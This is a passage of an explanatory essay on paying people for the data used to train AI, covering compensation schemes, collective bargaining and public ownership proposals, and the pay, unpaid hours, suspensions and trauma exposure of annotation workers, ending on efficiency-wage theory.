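1. **A record of who supplied what.** Lanier's plan would track every use. Later designs ask for less. Veseling (2026), in *RSL's AI use compensation plan for news*, describes an emerging web standard that lets publishers post their terms and prices in a form that software can read. A posted price does not prevent a crawler from ignoring it.
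2. **Someone to bargain.** *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) gives this job to trusted intermediaries that represent large groups. They would negotiate over pay, but also over what developers may build with the data and what they must report.
3. **A rule for dividing the money.** *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026) compares rules for paying publishers when an AI answer uses their articles. Premium publishers got about 42 percent of the revenue under equal credit and 46 to 50 percent under rules based on provenance, or where the information came from. Equal credit also favored commentary over original reporting, because outlets duplicate one another's news more than their opinions.
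4. **Enforcement.** Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025), in *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, discuss a "learnright", a legal right to license work for AI training. Tech Policy Press' *Copyright Law Wasn't Built for the AI Era* proposes audits of training data, rewards for employees who report unauthorized use, and penalties well above the license fee. The audits would cover only what went into a model, so nobody would have to trace an answer back to its sources.

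### The Anthropic memo

At least one leading developer has considered such a scheme. In 2021, a few months after Anthropic was founded, its leaders circulated an internal memo titled "An Economic Model for Compensating Data Producers". The memo became public as an exhibit in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the lawsuit over pirated books.

RadicalxChange, a nonprofit that Weyl founded, campaigns for data dignity. Its memo *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026) argues that a few large companies train AI on the work of scattered people, keep the profits, and in the long run make that work obsolete. The author expects that if nothing changes, AI companies will become more unpopular but keep taking data, creators will try to wall off their work, and governments will crack down, probably on AI in general.

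The memo proposes paying data producers a fraction of the profits from the models they helped train. Each trained model would be a kind of company, with contributors holding shares in proportion to what they put in. The author called this "a sort of 'guaranteed basic capital' for the machine age." Companies would grant the shares voluntarily at first, then as a norm, and eventually as a legal right.

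Accounts differ on who wrote the memo. RadicalxChange's March 2026 announcement, *Anthropic's Unsealed Memo Validates Data Dignity*, names Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as the author. The later essay says the author is unknown and that Amodei, co-founder Chris Olah and researcher Andy Jones wrote notes in the margins. The announcement may have mistaken Amodei's notes for the memo itself. Either way, Anthropic's leaders took the idea seriously, but it is unclear whether Amodei proposed it.

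Amodei doubted that the arrangement would come about by itself. The announcement quotes him blaming "collective action problems or blunt government action." A developer with $10 billion in profit that gave a tenth of it to contributors would have $1 billion less to spend on computing than an equally profitable rival that trained on the same text for free. RadicalxChange reports that no AI company has since built or publicly proposed such a scheme.

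A rule that bound every developer would remove that disadvantage, and some developers might gain from it. Nick Vincent, who studies how people can use their data as leverage, imagines an American lab about to lose $5 billion in contracts to a cheaper model that a rival trained on the lab's outputs. Strict rules on training data would cost the lab $3 billion in payments to creators but save the contracts, leaving it $2 billion better off. This assumes the rules would protect both human writing and model outputs, which is far from certain.

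### Dividing the money by the training recipe

Developers often object that valuing each item of data would cost more than the item is worth. In *How AI Companies Can Pay Fair Rates for the Content They Need*, Weyl and Castro Fernandez argue that developers already produce the necessary figures whenever they train a model. Scaling laws, such as the Chinchilla formula, indicate how much of a model's value comes from data. The proportions of books, code, news and other sources in the training text, known as the data mixture, indicate how to divide that amount among the sources.

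*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) describes how developers fit formulas that predict a model's performance from its mixture of training text, then pick the proportions that should work best for the tasks they care about. At the best mixture, swapping a few tokens of news for a few tokens of forum posts would neither help nor hurt, because the developer would already have made any swap that helped. The last token from each source is therefore worth the same, so each source's share of the payment can equal its share of the training text.

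The following simplified example is original and uses made-up sources. A model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, is worth $1 billion after salaries and running costs.

1. By the Chinchilla formula, 1 percent more text would lower the model's loss by 0.000134, and 1 percent more parameters would lower it by 0.000143.
2. Text accounts for 48 percent of the combined improvement. If each input earns in proportion to what a little more of it would add, the suppliers of text get $480 million, and the rest pays for the model's size.
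3. The mixture divides the $480 million.

| Source | Tokens available | Share of training text | Payment | Payment per million tokens available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journalism | 0.2 trillion | 10% | $48 million | $240 |
| Books | 0.8 trillion | 20% | $96 million | $120 |
| Forums | 4 trillion | 30% | $144 million | $36 |
| Other web pages | 20 trillion | 40% | $192 million | $9.60 |

The developer trains on the journalism five times but on only a fifth of the other web pages, so a token of journalism earns 25 times as much. Even so, a 1,000-word news article (about 1,300 tokens) would earn 31 cents. Someone who had written 100,000 tokens of forum posts would get $3.60.

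The method takes little computation because it values whole categories, so an investigation that took a year earns the same rate as a rewritten press release. A mediator would have to decide whether to split the journalism money differently. Shapley values could allow finer distinctions. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) estimates them from 64 random orders of the data sources, using small stand-in models, which is practical for dozens of publishers but not for millions of writers.

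Developers could also reduce the payments without using less human work. Training a model a fifth of the size on the same text would cut the text's share from 48 to 35 percent, because a small model gains more from extra parameters. A developer could instead have a model rewrite the news articles and count the result as its own synthetic data. The journalists would get nothing for these rewrites unless the rules required tracing them to their originals. Because commercial developers keep their data mixtures secret, the method also depends on the kind of audit that a learnright would require.

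### Permission to bargain together

In the United States, independent sellers who agree on a price risk breaking antitrust law. The law protects buyers from cartels, but it also stops scattered sellers from organizing against a dominant buyer. For example, Hospitals A and B could have asked up to $66,000 for their overlapping X-ray archives if they negotiated together, but only $6,000 each if they negotiated separately.

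RadicalxChange wants a narrow antitrust exemption that would let groups of rights holders negotiate jointly with the largest AI developers, with binding arbitration if talks fail. Congress gave farmers a similar exemption in the Capper-Volstead Act of 1922. The Trump administration's National AI Legislative Framework urges Congress to let rights holders negotiate collectively with AI companies. But a similar bill for news publishers, the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, has repeatedly passed the Senate Judiciary Committee without reaching a floor vote.

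Permission to bargain over data does not oblige AI companies to pay for it. Shah (2026), in *Ziff Davis CEO*, reports the US Justice Department's view that requiring AI companies to license publishers' work could hinder competition. Shah replies that licensing is already practical, though he runs a publisher that is suing OpenAI. ProMarket's *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access* (2025) partly agrees with the department, arguing that exclusive or expensive licenses could keep new developers out. If only three companies could afford the data, creators would have fewer competing buyers.

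RadicalxChange also claims that its exemption would work without settling whether training is fair use, which seems too optimistic. Dairy farmers can withhold their milk, but a developer that may lawfully copy an article doesn't need to negotiate with its writer. Binding arbitration could force the developer to pay, but the writer's bargaining power would then come from the arbitration, not from the right to organize.

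Groups of users face the same difficulty when they try to withhold data a company already has. A *data strike*, in which people stop using a service to pressure its owner, cuts off only new data. To withdraw the old data, strikers would need a right to have it deleted, which Europeans have in many cases, and a ban on models already trained on it.

### Public ownership instead

Public ownership would avoid the need to measure each person's contribution. Under Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, large developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic would pay a one-time tax by handing half of their shares to a publicly owned fund. The fund would pay every American a dividend, including people who have never written anything online. OpenAI has also called for a public wealth fund, with AI companies providing the initial money.

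RadicalxChange supports both shares for contributors and a stake for the public, but it opposes giving the public's shares directly to individuals. When Russia did this with state enterprises in the 1990s, well-connected buyers quickly acquired the shares at low prices. Data equity has the same weakness, because someone who received $30 of stock for old forum posts might well sell it at once. Contributors would remain owners only if they could not sell their shares.

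The essay also considers *partial common ownership*, in which a lab names a price for its model, pays a yearly fee based on that price, and must sell to any eligible buyer who offers that price. With a 5 percent fee, a lab that valued its model at $10 billion would owe $500 million a year. Declaring $4 billion instead would save it $300 million a year, but a public fund could then take the model for $4 billion. Taiwan used a similar system for land from 1954 to 1977, with the state as the only possible buyer. RadicalxChange concedes that the highest bidder for an AI model would be whoever could extract the most revenue from it, which may be what the public wants to restrain.

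A national fund also excludes most contributors. Americans would receive dividends from models trained on the writing of people in Brazil and Nigeria, who would get nothing.

### What each person would receive

These schemes could pay people enough to live on only if AI became enormously profitable. Suppose contributors equally split half of AI developers' total profits, close to the 48 percent in the example.

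| Developers' yearly profit | Per person, 6 billion internet users | Per person, 340 million Americans only |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $0.83 | $15 |
| $100 billion | $8 | $147 |
| $1 trillion | $83 | $1,470 |
| $10 trillion | $833 | $14,700 |

The world's most profitable companies each made a profit of roughly $100 billion in 2025, and $10 trillion is about a twelfth of world output. If payments were proportional to contributions, most people would get less than these averages, because a small number of people write most of what developers value.

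Eric Posner and Weyl suggested in *Radical Markets* (2018) that a family of four might one day earn more than $20,000 a year from data. Paying every American at that rate, $5,000 a person, would cost about $1.7 trillion a year. That sum is not absurd for the economy they imagined, in which AI accounted for a tenth of output, but it is hundreds of times what contractors now earn through the largest data companies. *The Missing Value of Data* (Bhutani, Ordoñez and Veldkamp, 2026) puts the value of all data, including data not used for AI, at about 1.5 percent of GDP. Even if firms paid out that full value every year, Americans would receive about $1,400 each.

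An extra $83 a year would matter far more to an Indian farmer than to a Norwegian dentist. But at any profit level that now looks likely, payments for data would only supplement most people's income, and nobody could live on them.

### Is producing data work?

A nurse who looks up a recipe on her day off produces search data, but few people would say she was working for Google. In everyday speech, calling something work implies that it takes effort, can reasonably come before other things, and deserves pay or thanks. The nurse could not reasonably delay her children's lunch to generate data, and her search adds almost nothing to the finished product. Someone who writes careful answers on a programming site has a better claim to be working, but much usage data comes from activity more like the nurse's.

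Unions and strikes may suit people who supply data even if clicking is not work in the ordinary sense, because labor law protects workers for reasons other than their effort. Most people have to sell their labor, an employer can usually manage without any one of them, and an employment contract lets the employer decide much of what they will do. People who supply data are in a similar position. Nearly everyone online gives up data, no large platform depends on any single user, and a company can find new uses for the data years later.

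This reply seems right about bargaining power, though it does not show that anyone deserves a wage for a click. It also weakens the case for some rival remedies. Giving each person legal ownership of their data would change little, since people bargaining alone would sell it cheaply or give it away. Breaking up the big platforms might not help much either, because a smaller platform could still do without any one user.

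### Selling privacy, and paying the wrong people

Some critics think personal data should not be for sale at any price. In 2017 the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, compared the market for personal data to the market for live human organs. Poor people would have the most reason to sell, and sellers who changed their minds could not easily remove what a model had learned from their data.

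The objection is strongest for medical records and private messages, and much weaker for a published novel. A mediator could also refuse some uses, or sell access for only one purpose. European law already gives people rights over their data that they cannot sign away. But a mediator that took a percentage of each sale would have an incentive to sell too much, so members would need a way to remove its managers.

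Another worry is that the money would go to whoever owns a large archive. This has happened so far, as few of the 73 known data deals share revenue with creators. Sag points out in *A handful of cherries does not make a sundae* that the deals cover a tiny fraction of the text that leading models need. Some lawmakers and authors want to cover the rest with a system like ASCAP, which collects royalties for American songwriters. Sag thinks an equivalent for language models would fail because no reliable technology can trace which works influenced an output. He argues that it would pay almost no one except the large rights holders who already have deals.

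Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) agrees that individual licensing reaches mainly the largest rights holders, and proposes a collective payment tied to the training of models. The French developer Mistral has itself called for a European content levy. A levy does not require tracing, but somebody still has to decide who gets the money. The law could reserve a share for creators. In the United States, for example, when an internet radio station plays a song, half of the royalty for the recording goes to its owner and half to the performers, regardless of the record company's wishes.

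Employees may be harder to protect than authors. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* describes how AI assistants that take notes in meetings also record how skilled people handle difficult clients or negotiations, which can become training material. Employers will often control these records. Quartz (2026) quotes Anna Kazlauskas, co-author of *The Economics of AI Training Data*, saying that people who teach an AI to do their job should own the model, but few employment contracts provide for that.

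Payment could also reduce how much everyone can read for free. Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026), in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, warn that as site owners close off material to AI companies, the most valuable human writing is the most likely to disappear. Vincent accepts that stricter rules would mean people have to pay for more knowledge. He proposes making it easy for communities to keep publishing openly, and perhaps defining some material as free for anyone to train on. Open material would still weaken other sellers' bargaining position, since a developer that can use a free encyclopedia will pay less for a commercial one.

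### Payment after the data are no longer needed

How long the payments last depends on what people are paid for. A fee for training data ends when developers stop wanting new data or find a cheaper substitute. This may already be happening to publishers. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) reports that training is becoming less common in the deals publishers sign.

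In *AI Isn't Going to Pay for Content*, Woahn (2026) expects publishers to earn more when AI systems use their material to answer questions. Woahn co-founded a company that sells this kind of access. Such payments could continue for as long as the world keeps changing. ProMarket describes a field experiment in which personalized news recommendations lost all their benefit after a day and a half without fresh data on what readers clicked. But these payments also depend on whether the material is needed, and they go to people with something new to offer, so a retired novelist might earn very little.

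Shares are different because their owner does not have to keep supplying anything. A pension works similarly, because people earn it while an employer needs them and collect it afterward. This is the best argument for asking for equity now, while developers still want fresh data and legal certainty and so have a reason to give something in return.

Whether the shares kept their value would depend on their terms. The memo proposed shares in a model, and developers replace models quickly. People who owned a tenth of a 2026 model might find that nobody used it by 2029 and that they had no claim on its successor, which was trained partly on the old model's output. To prevent this, the claim would have to pass to later models or apply to the whole company. Even a stake in the company can shrink. If the company issued 10 percent more shares each year and contributors got none of them, their 10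 percent stake would fall to 3.9 percent in ten years.

A stake also lasts only as long as the law that grants it. RadicalxChange argues that governments can cancel a basic income when it becomes inconvenient, whereas ownership is harder to take away. Alaska's experience only partly supports this. The state's oil fund has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982, although the oil industry needs very few of them as workers. In 2016, when oil revenue was low, the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, and the state supreme court upheld the veto the following year. Alaska's constitution protects the fund's principal but does not guarantee the dividend.

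Contributors would probably be safer with ordinary shares than with a special class of data equity, because a legislature could abolish the special class without touching anyone else's property, while cancelling ordinary shares would alarm every other investor. Alaskans could also still vote, so politicians who cut the dividend had to face them at the next election. Their case shows that a payment can continue after the economy stops needing the people who receive it, at least while those people have political power.

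## Pay and conditions in annotation work

Data dignity would mainly help people who now earn nothing for what they supply. Annotation workers are already paid to label, write, rank or grade material for AI training and testing, and developers still need them. Their pay and conditions are therefore the most direct evidence of how the AI industry treats the people whose input it depends on.

### From the developer to the worker

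Developers rarely employ annotators themselves. Google, for example, buys ratings of its AI products from GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary. GlobalLogic employs some of these raters and gets the rest through at least seven staffing firms, according to *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 survey report by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity. A rater may therefore follow GlobalLogic's rules on a Google project but have to ask a staffing firm for sick pay.

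In Kenya, outsourcing firms such as Sama have hired people to work in offices for clients including Meta and OpenAI. Other annotators work from home through online platforms such as Outlier and Remotasks, both owned by Scale AI.

The length of the chain makes it hard to say who is responsible for the worker. When workers have gone to court, Google and Meta have replied that the vendors are the employers, according to *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026) by SOMO, a Dutch organization that researches multinational companies. SOMO used public sources to map 30 vendors and found that a single client sometimes provided 14 to 48 percent of a vendor's revenue, while large technology companies contracted with several vendors at once. A vendor that raises its prices to pay workers more therefore risks losing a client it cannot replace.

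In 2023, American raters working for the vendor Appen on a Google project won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour after complaints and union-backed organizing. A year later Google ended its contract with Appen, which had supplied about 30 percent of the vendor's revenue, and Appen cut at least 100 direct employees. Google said it wanted to improve efficiency and would move the work to new suppliers. The timing does not prove that the raise led Google to end the contract, but managers at other vendors may well have concluded that it did.

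Disputes between companies also hurt workers who have no part in them. In June 2025 Meta announced that it would buy 49 percent of Scale AI. Google, which reportedly provided about a fifth of Scale AI's revenue, quickly said it would stop using the company, apparently to keep its plans from Meta. A month later Scale AI dismissed 200 employees and 500 contractors. Scale AI told SOMO that no evidence linked Meta's investment to contributors' earnings or opportunities.

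Developers could use their buying power to demand better conditions, as they already do for security. Amazon's cloud service checks the cybersecurity of the annotation vendors it recommends to customers, and whether the vendors' employees sign secrecy agreements. SOMO found no indication that it checks how the vendors treat those employees. Google has guidelines for buying data work ethically, and Microsoft has studied the human rights risks in its own supply chain, including low wages and unpaid labor. Neither publishes enough about its vendors for outsiders to tell whether these efforts have changed anything.

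### What the work pays

Published pay figures run from about $1 to $300 an hour, but they measure different things. Some are rates that platforms advertise, some are wages that workers report, and a few are earnings divided by all the hours worked.

*The AI Training Rate Card*, from the commercial job board AITraining.jobs, collects advertised rates from platforms' public listings and covers November 7 to December 4, 2026. AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), a story by the news agency AFP published in Dawn, covers workers in Kenya and Colombia as well as Outlier's listed rates.

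Two older sources better reflect what workers took home. In 2018 Kotaro Hara and colleagues analyzed 3.8 million tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and counted the time workers spent looking for tasks and doing unpaid work. In 2023 *Time* magazine reported the pay of Sama employees in Kenya who had labeled violent and sexual text for OpenAI.

| Work | Pay | What the figure measures |
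|---|---|---|
| Law, medicine and finance, open to US residents | $24 to $300 an hour | Advertised: medians at the lowest- and highest-paying platforms (AITraining.jobs) |
| Math and science, open to US residents | $90 an hour | Advertised: median across platforms (AITraining.jobs) |
| Specialists on Outlier | $30 to $50 an hour | Advertised (Dawn) |
| Full-time employees in the US | $21 an hour | Reported by workers, before unpaid time (AWU-CWA and TechEquity) |
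| Part-time employees in the US | $14.60 an hour | Reported by workers, before unpaid time (AWU-CWA and TechEquity) |
| Small tasks on Mechanical Turk, 2018 | about $2 an hour | Median received, including unpaid time (Hara and colleagues) |
| Labeling disturbing text at Sama, 2021–22 | $1.32 to $2 an hour | Take-home pay (*Time*) |
| One worker on five platforms, Colombia | 5 to 25 cents a task | Her own account (Dawn) |

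The Kenyan figures are several years old, but *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) still described a workforce that often earns a few dollars a day.

Experts' pay depends almost as much on the platform as on the field. Platforms' median advertised rates ranged from $20 to $141 an hour for lawyers and from $37 to $180 for doctors and nurses. Both ranges include jobs in every country, so part of the difference between platforms reflects where they hire.

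The lowest pay alleged in AFP's story is about one cent, from Remotasks, for tasks that can take several hours. Scale AI told AFP that its hourly rates match or exceed the minimum wage wherever it operates. The two statements may conflict less than they appear to. If a company prices a task by estimating how long it should take, the estimated hourly rate can be lawful while a worker who needs ten times as long earns a tenth of it.

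### Hours that earn nothing

The median worker in the US survey earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $435. Two-thirds of respondents also spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and a quarter spent more than eight. Only 30 percent earned anything for this time. Counting three unpaid hours of waiting lowers the median worker's effective wage to $13.59 an hour, and counting eight lowers it to $11.76.

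Unpaid time includes tests and training as well as waiting. Just over half of respondents were not paid for the tests they had to pass to qualify for work. A quarter of all respondents, and more than half of independent contractors, were not paid for training.

Time limits can also leave workers unpaid for part of their work. A rater for Telus, a large vendor, said she had five minutes to check a video that might last three hours, and was paid for only five minutes if she took ten. On one Outlier project, workers had two hours to provoke an AI model into misbehaving and earned nothing if they failed.

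Only 22 respondents had ever worked out their pay with waiting time included, and 16 of them believed it had fallen below the minimum wage at some point. People who suspect they earn too little are more likely to do this calculation, so the proportion among all workers is probably lower.

The whole sample has a similar weakness, because AWU-CWA and TechEquity recruited respondents through social media and workers' networks, which probably attracted people with complaints or union contacts. The report also gives the share of independent contractors as 19 percent in one place and 23 percent in another. The report is good evidence that these practices exist at major vendors but weak evidence of how common they are. Allwork.Space's *Report Finds Widespread Worker Exploitation in Online Gig Economy* (2025) describes a broader study of online work, in which only 4 of 16 platforms ensured that workers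 earned the minimum wage.

Nobody seems to have measured experts' pay with unpaid hours included. Even if every hour is paid, a high hourly rate may not amount to much income. A lawyer who gets ten hours of work a week at $100 an hour, on a project that ends after three months, earns $13,000. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes expert annotation work as precarious despite rates of $150 an hour and more. The workers include professionals facing layoffs and new graduates who cannot find other jobs.

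### Suspension and secrecy

Annotators can lose their income without warning. In the US survey, 31 percent had been suspended, and most of them earned nothing during that time. Automated systems often flag workers for missing a target, and only 14 percent of respondents found those targets completely clear. One former Outlier worker lost access for three months, with no formal way to appeal, until a manager stepped in. The worker concluded that an automated flag was the only cause.

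A platform can also leave a whole region, as Remotasks did in March 2024 when it closed thousands of accounts in African countries. Mophat Okinyi documents the closures for the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which annotators and content moderators study their own workplaces. The main collection contains the work of 19 people in Venezuela, Kenya, Syria, Brazil, France and Germany, who chose their own questions and interviewed their colleagues. This method cannot show how common a problem is, but it can reveal practices that an outside researcher might not think to ask about. Alexis Chávez, for example, describes how Mechanical Turk pays some workers in Amazon gift cards, which makes them more dependent on the company.

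Nondisclosure agreements make these conditions harder to challenge. Workers who cannot discuss their jobs with other workers or new employers have trouble organizing or leaving. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), from Germany's development agency GIZ, notes that many data workers in South Asia, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa have no written terms of employment.

### Disturbing material

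People have to look at examples of abuse or violence to make a model recognize it. Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan annotator, told AFP that he spent whole days outlining wounds in photographs of dead people, without mental health support. Another Kenyan, Michael Geoffrey Asia, told Koebler that he spent eight hours a day labeling pornography and then worked a second job posing as an AI companion in sexual chats. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder, and the work damaged his marriage.

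The largest body of clinical evidence comes from a lawsuit that former Facebook moderators in Kenya brought against Meta and Sama. In December 2024 *The Guardian* reported that a psychiatrist had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 of them. That is a large number of cases from one workplace, but it does not show how common the disorder is among moderators generally, because those assessed had volunteered and were seeking damages.

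Scale AI told AFP that it warns workers before they see sensitive content, lets them stop a task at any time, and offers mental health resources and an anonymous hotline. The US survey partly supports the claim that workers have a choice. Most respondents could decline such material or move to another project, although 11 percent said they would lose their jobs if they did not sign a consent form. One Telus worker, who described seeing videos of people dying, feared that there would be no other tasks to do. Workers who lose the day's pay by refusing a task have little real choice. Sixty-two percent of respondents had employers that provided no mental health support.

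### Why people take the work

Many American respondents wanted to keep their jobs if the pay and conditions improved. They liked working from home and choosing their hours. About a third reported a disability, and some said that illness or caring for relatives ruled out a conventional job. Others had made friends among their colleagues.

These benefits also make it harder for a worker to leave. A mother who can't afford childcare may accept $14 an hour because the job lets her stay with her daughter. The Data Workers' Inquiry includes a report on Syrian refugees in Lebanon titled "If I Had Another Job, I Would Not Accept Data Annotation Tasks". In *Data Work and Platform Extractivism*, Posada (2026) draws on interviews with 38 data workers, most of them in Venezuela, and argues that the industry depends on existing inequality between people and between countries. A platform that pays in dollars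 can attract educated workers cheaply during an economic crisis.

### Unions, associations and lawsuits

Workers have begun to organize despite the secrecy agreements. The Data Labelers Association in Nairobi had about 800 members in October 2025. It wants better pay and benefits, mental health care and an end to strict nondisclosure agreements. In Germany, workers at TikTok and at the outsourcing firms Majorel and Telus have formed works councils, elected bodies that employers must consult. Content moderators in Spain have gone on strike.

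A new network, Data Workers United, aims to connect these groups. Dachwitz (2026), in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte*, reports that more than a hundred people joined its first online meeting in late November. The Distributed AI Research Institute and the Berlin nonprofit Superrr support the network, and a charitable fund in the network of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar pays for it. Data Workers United is too new to have won anything for its members, but the organizers plan to spend two years building it and hope to hold a world congress in the fall of 2027.

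In September 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that the country's courts could hear the moderators' claims against Meta, although Sama had employed them. The ruling allowed the case to proceed but did not decide whether Meta was liable. In the United States, workers have sued Scale AI over unpaid wages, their classification as contractors and exposure to traumatic content. These cases were still open in October 2025, when Scale AI declined to discuss them with AFP.

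### New rules for platform work

As of October 2025, Kenya and most other countries had no law specifically on annotation work. Two new sets of rules for platform workers could cover part of the industry, although their drafters also had drivers and couriers in mind.

The EU's Platform Work Directive presumes that people are employees if a platform controls their work, unless the company proves otherwise. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, explain that platforms must also tell workers how automated systems judge them, and that only a human may suspend or dismiss a worker. The Outlier worker who lost three months' pay would have benefited from that last rule.

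Member states had to put the directive into national law by December 2, 2026. All but four missed the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026). Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had passed laws by December 1. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026) lists alongside them. The EU's Court of Justice can fine the others, as it fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for being late to implement a different directive.

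The directive, as adopted, covers work done inside the EU, wherever the platform is based. It would protect someone in Berlin who rates answers for an American platform, but not someone in Nairobi who does the same job for a German one. Because annotation is easy to move, stronger rights in Europe could encourage platforms to hire elsewhere.

An international treaty could reduce that problem. On June 12, 2026, the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, adopted its first convention on platform work by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions (Human Rights Watch, *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work*, 2026). It covers employees and the self-employed, online and in person (Eurofound, *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193*, 2026). Governments have 12 to 18 months to consider ratifying it (WageIndicator, *A Historic Milestone for Platform Workers Worldwide*). Such conventions normally take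 effect a year after two countries have ratified them, so this one is unlikely to bind anyone before mid-2027.

Some annotators may fall outside the treaty even in countries that ratify it. The ILO's *Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026* (2026) defines a platform as a business that organizes work with automated decision-making systems. That describes Remotasks well, but an outsourcing firm whose human supervisors assign work in an office might argue that it is not a platform.

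### What the industry spends on these workers

Developers pay more for scarce skills, so experts can earn several times as much per hour as general raters. Experts also keep a larger share of what the client spends. Mercor pays its contractors 60 to 70 percent of its revenue. By contrast, OpenAI's contract with Sama set a price of $12.50 an hour, according to *Time*, and the Kenyans who read the text took home 11 to 16 percent of it. Sama replied that the price also covered offices, benefits, team leaders and quality checkers. Mercor's contractors usually provide their own workspace and benefits, which explains some of the difference but probably not all of it.

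The industry spends much less on workers' health. Only 23 percent of the American respondents had health insurance from their employer. A quarter relied on public assistance, mainly food aid and Medicaid, the government health insurance for people with low incomes. Taxpayers therefore paid for part of these workers' food and health care. The vendors also had little reason to consider workers' long-term health, since half of respondents had been in their current job for a year or less.

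Many other low-paid American jobs offer similar terms, so annotation may not be unusually harsh. But although developers need annotators, annotators evidently don't get better terms than workers in those other jobs.

Annotation companies can treat workers better despite competition. Tinkogroup, an Estonian company with a remote workforce mainly in Ukraine, made 15 changes to its policies and employment terms while Fairwork, an Oxford-based project that rates companies' labor standards, was evaluating it (Fairwork, 2026). But it made these changes under outside scrutiny, and other vendors could have made similar ones if better data alone had repaid the expense.

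### Does low pay make the data worse?

Developers would have a selfish reason to pay annotators more if low pay made the data worse. *Fairshare Data Pricing via Data Valuation for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) models a market where this happens. In the model, good annotators have better alternatives, so they leave first when pay is too low. The buyer saves money at first but ends up with worse data and, eventually, worse models.

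In this invented example, a developer needs medical questions and offers everyone the same rate because it can't tell in advance who is good. Five nurses could each earn $30 an hour elsewhere, and an hour of each nurse's work is worth $60 to the developer. Five people without training could each earn $10 an hour elsewhere, and an hour of each person's work is worth $18. At $12 an hour, only the untrained people accept, and the developer gains $30 an hour in total. At $30, everyone accepts, and the developer gains more, $90 an hour in total, even though it loses money on the untrained people.

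Zhang and colleagues propose pricing data by how much it improves the model. They tested this in a simulated market by training open models on math, medical and physical reasoning problems. Sellers earned more, good data stayed available, and buyers got better performance for their money.

The result depends on good workers having well-paid alternatives. Suppose hospitals cut jobs and the nurses could earn only $11 elsewhere. The developer could then pay $12, keep all ten people and gain $270 an hour. The data would be as good as before, but the nurses would be much poorer. One American rater seemed to have this in mind when explaining that vendors could offer so little because "they know the job market sucks." If AI reduced the demand for nurses, developers could pay them less for the same reason.

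Experiments on real workers have found that higher pay improves the quality of work only in some cases. In 2009 Winter Mason and Duncan Watts varied the pay for simple tasks on Mechanical Turk and found that people who were paid more completed more tasks but did not do them more accurately. Leib Litman and colleagues reported in 2015 that pay made little difference to the quality of American workers' answers, but that Indian workers gave worse answers when their pay was very low. The same year, Chien-Ju Ho and colleagues found that bonuses for good work improved quality only on tasks where extra effort could improve the result. Extra effort probably improves a medical rubric, but it may not help a worker choose the more polite of two answers.

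The effect of fatigue is clearer, at least in radiology, a related kind of work. In 2010 Elizabeth Krupinski and colleagues had 40 radiologists look for fractures in X-rays before and after a day of reading scans. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their average accuracy fell from 0.885 to 0.852. The drop was small, and the study did not measure the effects of months of exhaustion or trauma.

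None of these experiments involved people training a modern language model. The closest evidence comes from annotators' own reports. More than half of the American respondents with time limits thought the limits were often too short for accurate work, and most respondents regularly received tasks they weren't trained for. One fact checker guessed that poor instructions caused 75 percent of bad work. In late 2024, Google began encouraging raters to judge the parts of specialized answers they understood rather than pass the answers to someone with more knowledge. UCLA Anderson Review reports that eight Democratic members of Congress warned AI companies that poor conditions put the quality of their systems at risk. That is plausible, but workers and their allies have an interest in saying so, and the US survey did not measure the accuracy of the labels.

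Even where bad conditions cause errors, a developer may find it cheaper to correct the errors than to improve the conditions. Suppose a well-rested rater costs $15 an hour and is right 90 percent of the time, while three hurried raters cost $4 an hour each and are each right 80 percent of the time. If the three raters' mistakes are independent, their majority vote is also right about 90 percent of the time, and it costs $12 an hour.

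If the instructions were wrong or no rater knew the subject, all the raters would fail together, and hiring more like them would not help. A developer therefore has a direct reason to pay for clear instructions, training and expertise. Data quality gives it a reason to pay for health insurance or counseling only if healthier workers make fewer mistakes and these benefits cost less than hiring more raters to outvote the mistakes.

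## Does needing human input give an optimizer reason to care about people?

Annotation vendors need their workers but give few of them health insurance. Those workers are fairly easy to replace, though, and an optimizer that needed scarcer human input might treat people better. Economists and AI researchers have suggested several reasons why it might, and how good these reasons are depends on whether the optimizer is a firm, a state or an AI pursuing its own objective.

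### Paying people enough to work well

An employer can lose money by cutting wages. *Efficiency Wage Models of Unemployment* (Yellen, 1984) surveys the theory of *efficiency wages*, in which workers' productivity depends on their pay. Economists first proposed the theory for poor countries, where badly paid workers may be too hungry or ill to do much work.

| Daily wage | Units of work done | Cost per unit |
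|---|---|---|
| $4 | 2 | $2.00 |
| $6 | 6 | $1.00 |
| $8 | 7 | $1.14 |
| $10 | 7.5 | $1.33 |

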